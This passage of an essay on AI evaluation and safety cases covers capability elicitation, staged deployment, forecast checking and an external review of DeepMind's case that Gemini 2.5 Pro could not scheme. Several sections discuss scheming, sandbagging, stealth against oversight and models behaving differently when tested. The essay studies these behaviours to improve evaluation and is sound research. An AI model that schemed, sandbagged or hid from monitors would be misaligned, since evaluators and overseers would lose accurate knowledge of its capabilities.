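To claim that a system can't do something dangerous, evaluators should try harder to elicit it than anyone who might misuse the system. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) suggests giving evaluators advantages that the public lacks, such as permission to fine-tune the model and access to a version without safety training. Evaluators can also keep increasing their effort and see whether the score levels off. But a score that has levelled off may rise again when someone invents a better method, as GPT-4 Turbo's did with new scaffolding. If the concern is what a model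 might do on its own, Barnett and Thiergart don't think anyone currently knows how to justify claiming that elicitation was adequate.

They add that failure at a harmless stand-in for a dangerous task supports a claim of inability only if the dangerous task requires the ability to do the stand-in. A model that fails to write a virus by the usual method might still write one by an unusual method.

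The system's performance must also not depend on whether it is being tested. Evaluators can replay real requests, or add or remove signs of a test and see whether behaviour changes. If it doesn't, this shows only that the signs they varied don't matter, and the system might still react to one they overlooked.

### Predictions before the results

A company can check several conditions at once by releasing the agent in stages. It might start with five engineers who review every repair. If the first 299 repairs contain no serious fault, the company can rule out a rate above 1% with 95% confidence, provided that later work is similar and that the faults are independent. But later work may differ, since the five engineers may pick easy tasks. A small release is also unlikely to reveal a one-in-a-million disaster.

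Deployment can also change the conditions that made the agent succeed. Trott recounts one of Steel's examples, in which an irrigation project let a Malaysian village grow two rice crops a year. Everyone earned more at first, but the landowners now needed to harvest quickly, so they rented machines instead of hiring their poorer neighbours. Engineers who get used to the agent may likewise stop writing the documentation it relies on. The company therefore has to keep monitoring results even after the early stages go well.

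Monitoring is more informative if the company writes down its forecast first. Suppose the 55% forecast came from a test of 1,000 tasks instead of 100, and the company then gives the agent 200 of its own tasks.

| Kind of task | Number | Predicted successes | Actual successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 60 | 54 | 54 |
| Long | 140 | 56 | 35 |
| All | 200 | 110 | 89 |

The agent's success rate is 10.5 points below the forecast, about two and a half times the combined standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The whole shortfall comes from long tasks, and engineers who read the failed tasks would soon notice the contradictory instructions. Without a written forecast, people could easily believe that 89 successes was roughly what they had expected.

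Medical researchers can't always compare their estimates for a target population with what happened there. In *When, why and how are estimated effects transported between populations?*, Manke-Reimers, Brugger and colleagues (2025) found only 20 studies that used transport methods mainly to answer a practical question. Nine had complete data on treatments and outcomes in the target population, but another nine had none, so the researchers in those studies couldn't check their estimates.

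In *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, Chan proposes testing whether developers can predict how their models will behave. A regulator looks at a developer's evaluations and builds a new, more varied set. It describes the new tasks to the developer, who must predict, without running the model, whether it will succeed at each one. If the predictions are little better than chance, the regulator might ask for more evaluations, require closer monitoring or block the release.

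Chan takes 50% accuracy as chance for yes-or-no predictions, but this is too low when one answer is much more common. A developer who knew only the coding agent's overall score could predict success every time and be right on 80% of tasks like those in the test. Chan's better suggestion is to compare the developer with a control group that knows only basic facts, such as the model's size and how much computing power went into training it.

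If regulators punish underestimates more heavily than overestimates, a developer could also game the test by always overestimating what a model can do. To discourage this, Chan suggests judging the developer's reasoning as well as its predictions. Chan also acknowledges that running more evaluations might be more useful than predicting their results. A developer who can predict the results of one set of tests from another may still fail to predict what happens in deployment, unless the predicted set includes real deployment tasks.

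### Google DeepMind's case that a model could not scheme

Developers sometimes present evaluation results as part of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In 2025, Google DeepMind published one about scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that the developer did not intend. The company argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro was almost certainly incapable of causing severe harm through scheming when used internally. Stephen Barrett, Robin Bloomfield and colleagues examined the safety case in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026).

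DeepMind argued that a model would need two abilities to cause severe harm by scheming: situational awareness, meaning enough knowledge of its own circumstances, and the stealth of a highly skilled person. It reasoned that ordinary oversight had stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging the company, so a model under similar oversight would need comparable skill. It then used evaluations on stand-in tasks to argue that Gemini lacked these abilities.

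The argument has several strengths. DeepMind didn't have to show that the model had good goals, which is much harder, and its conclusion holds if the model lacks even one of the two abilities. Suppose that, despite the results, there is a 10% chance that the model has each ability. If the two chances are independent, the chance that it has both is 1%. But if a single cause, such as deliberate underperformance, could explain both sets of low scores, the chance could be as high as 10%. DeepMind also published its evaluations, listed weaknesses in its own argument and limited its claim to the model and its immediate successors within four months. The reviewers praised the case as unusually explicit.

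They judged that the evaluations moderately supported the claim that Gemini did badly on the tasks DeepMind had designed, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked these abilities in deployment. They gave no probabilities because the pieces of evidence overlapped and any numbers would have been highly subjective.

Much of the gap comes from conditions that nobody could check. The case didn't specify whether "the model" included scaffolding, long-term memory and tools, so the reviewers couldn't tell whether DeepMind had tested the system it would deploy. "Internal deployment" might have meant use by DeepMind alone or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, so they couldn't check overlap either. They also found that the tests of situational awareness were narrow and that the tests of stealth were less independent than you would expect from their number.

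The reviewers also objected that DeepMind had not proved that the model wasn't sandbagging. No behavioural test could prove that, so the standard is too high. But they could reasonably expect DeepMind to provide *some* evidence, perhaps from fine-tuning or from the model's internal activity. Their broader conclusion, that behavioural tests alone can't justify a deployment decision with such high stakes, doesn't depend on demanding proof.

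The reviewers cited two accidents to show that severe harm doesn't require stealth. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers. In 2012, bad code cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes, though that is below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe financial harm. Neither accident involved scheming, but the CrowdStrike failure shows that one bad change can get past ordinary controls and do enormous damage. That weakens DeepMind's claim that a scheming model would need exceptional stealth.

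The reviewers judged the case by the standard for a deployment decision, although they couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used it for one. If it was only exploratory research, many of the omissions matter less. The reviewers also consider its shortcomings typical of the field. Any developer that relies on such a case should follow their advice to state in advance what would invalidate it, such as a model update or a wider release. The case depends on the model lacking certain abilities, and developers are trying to build some of them, because planning and awareness of circumstances make a product more useful.

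### Declaring the assumptions

Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers list the assumptions behind their evaluations, justify them and submit them to independent experts. For an existing model, a developer would have to argue that it had considered every relevant way the model could cause harm, that its stand-in tasks were valid and that it had elicited the model's capabilities adequately. To make claims about future models from today's results, a developer would need further assumptions, such as that warning signs will appear early enough to act on.

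DeepMind would have had to declare which system and which deployment its results covered. Such a declaration would be less useful if a developer could simply write "our tests are representative." A diagram like Pearl and Bareinboim's would make it harder to be vague, because a critic could point to a missing arrow and ask for evidence that it should be left out.

More controversially, Barnett and Thiergart propose halting high-risk development unless the assumptions are very likely to hold, and they think many of the assumptions about models acting on their own can't be justified today. Applied strictly, their rule could stop such work even if no evaluation had found a danger. That is reasonable if a mistake could be catastrophic and irreversible, but hard to defend if the worst likely outcome is a bad software repair. Regulators could require the declaration in both cases but halt development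 only in the first. In the second, they could let the company use the agent as long as engineers review its repairs.
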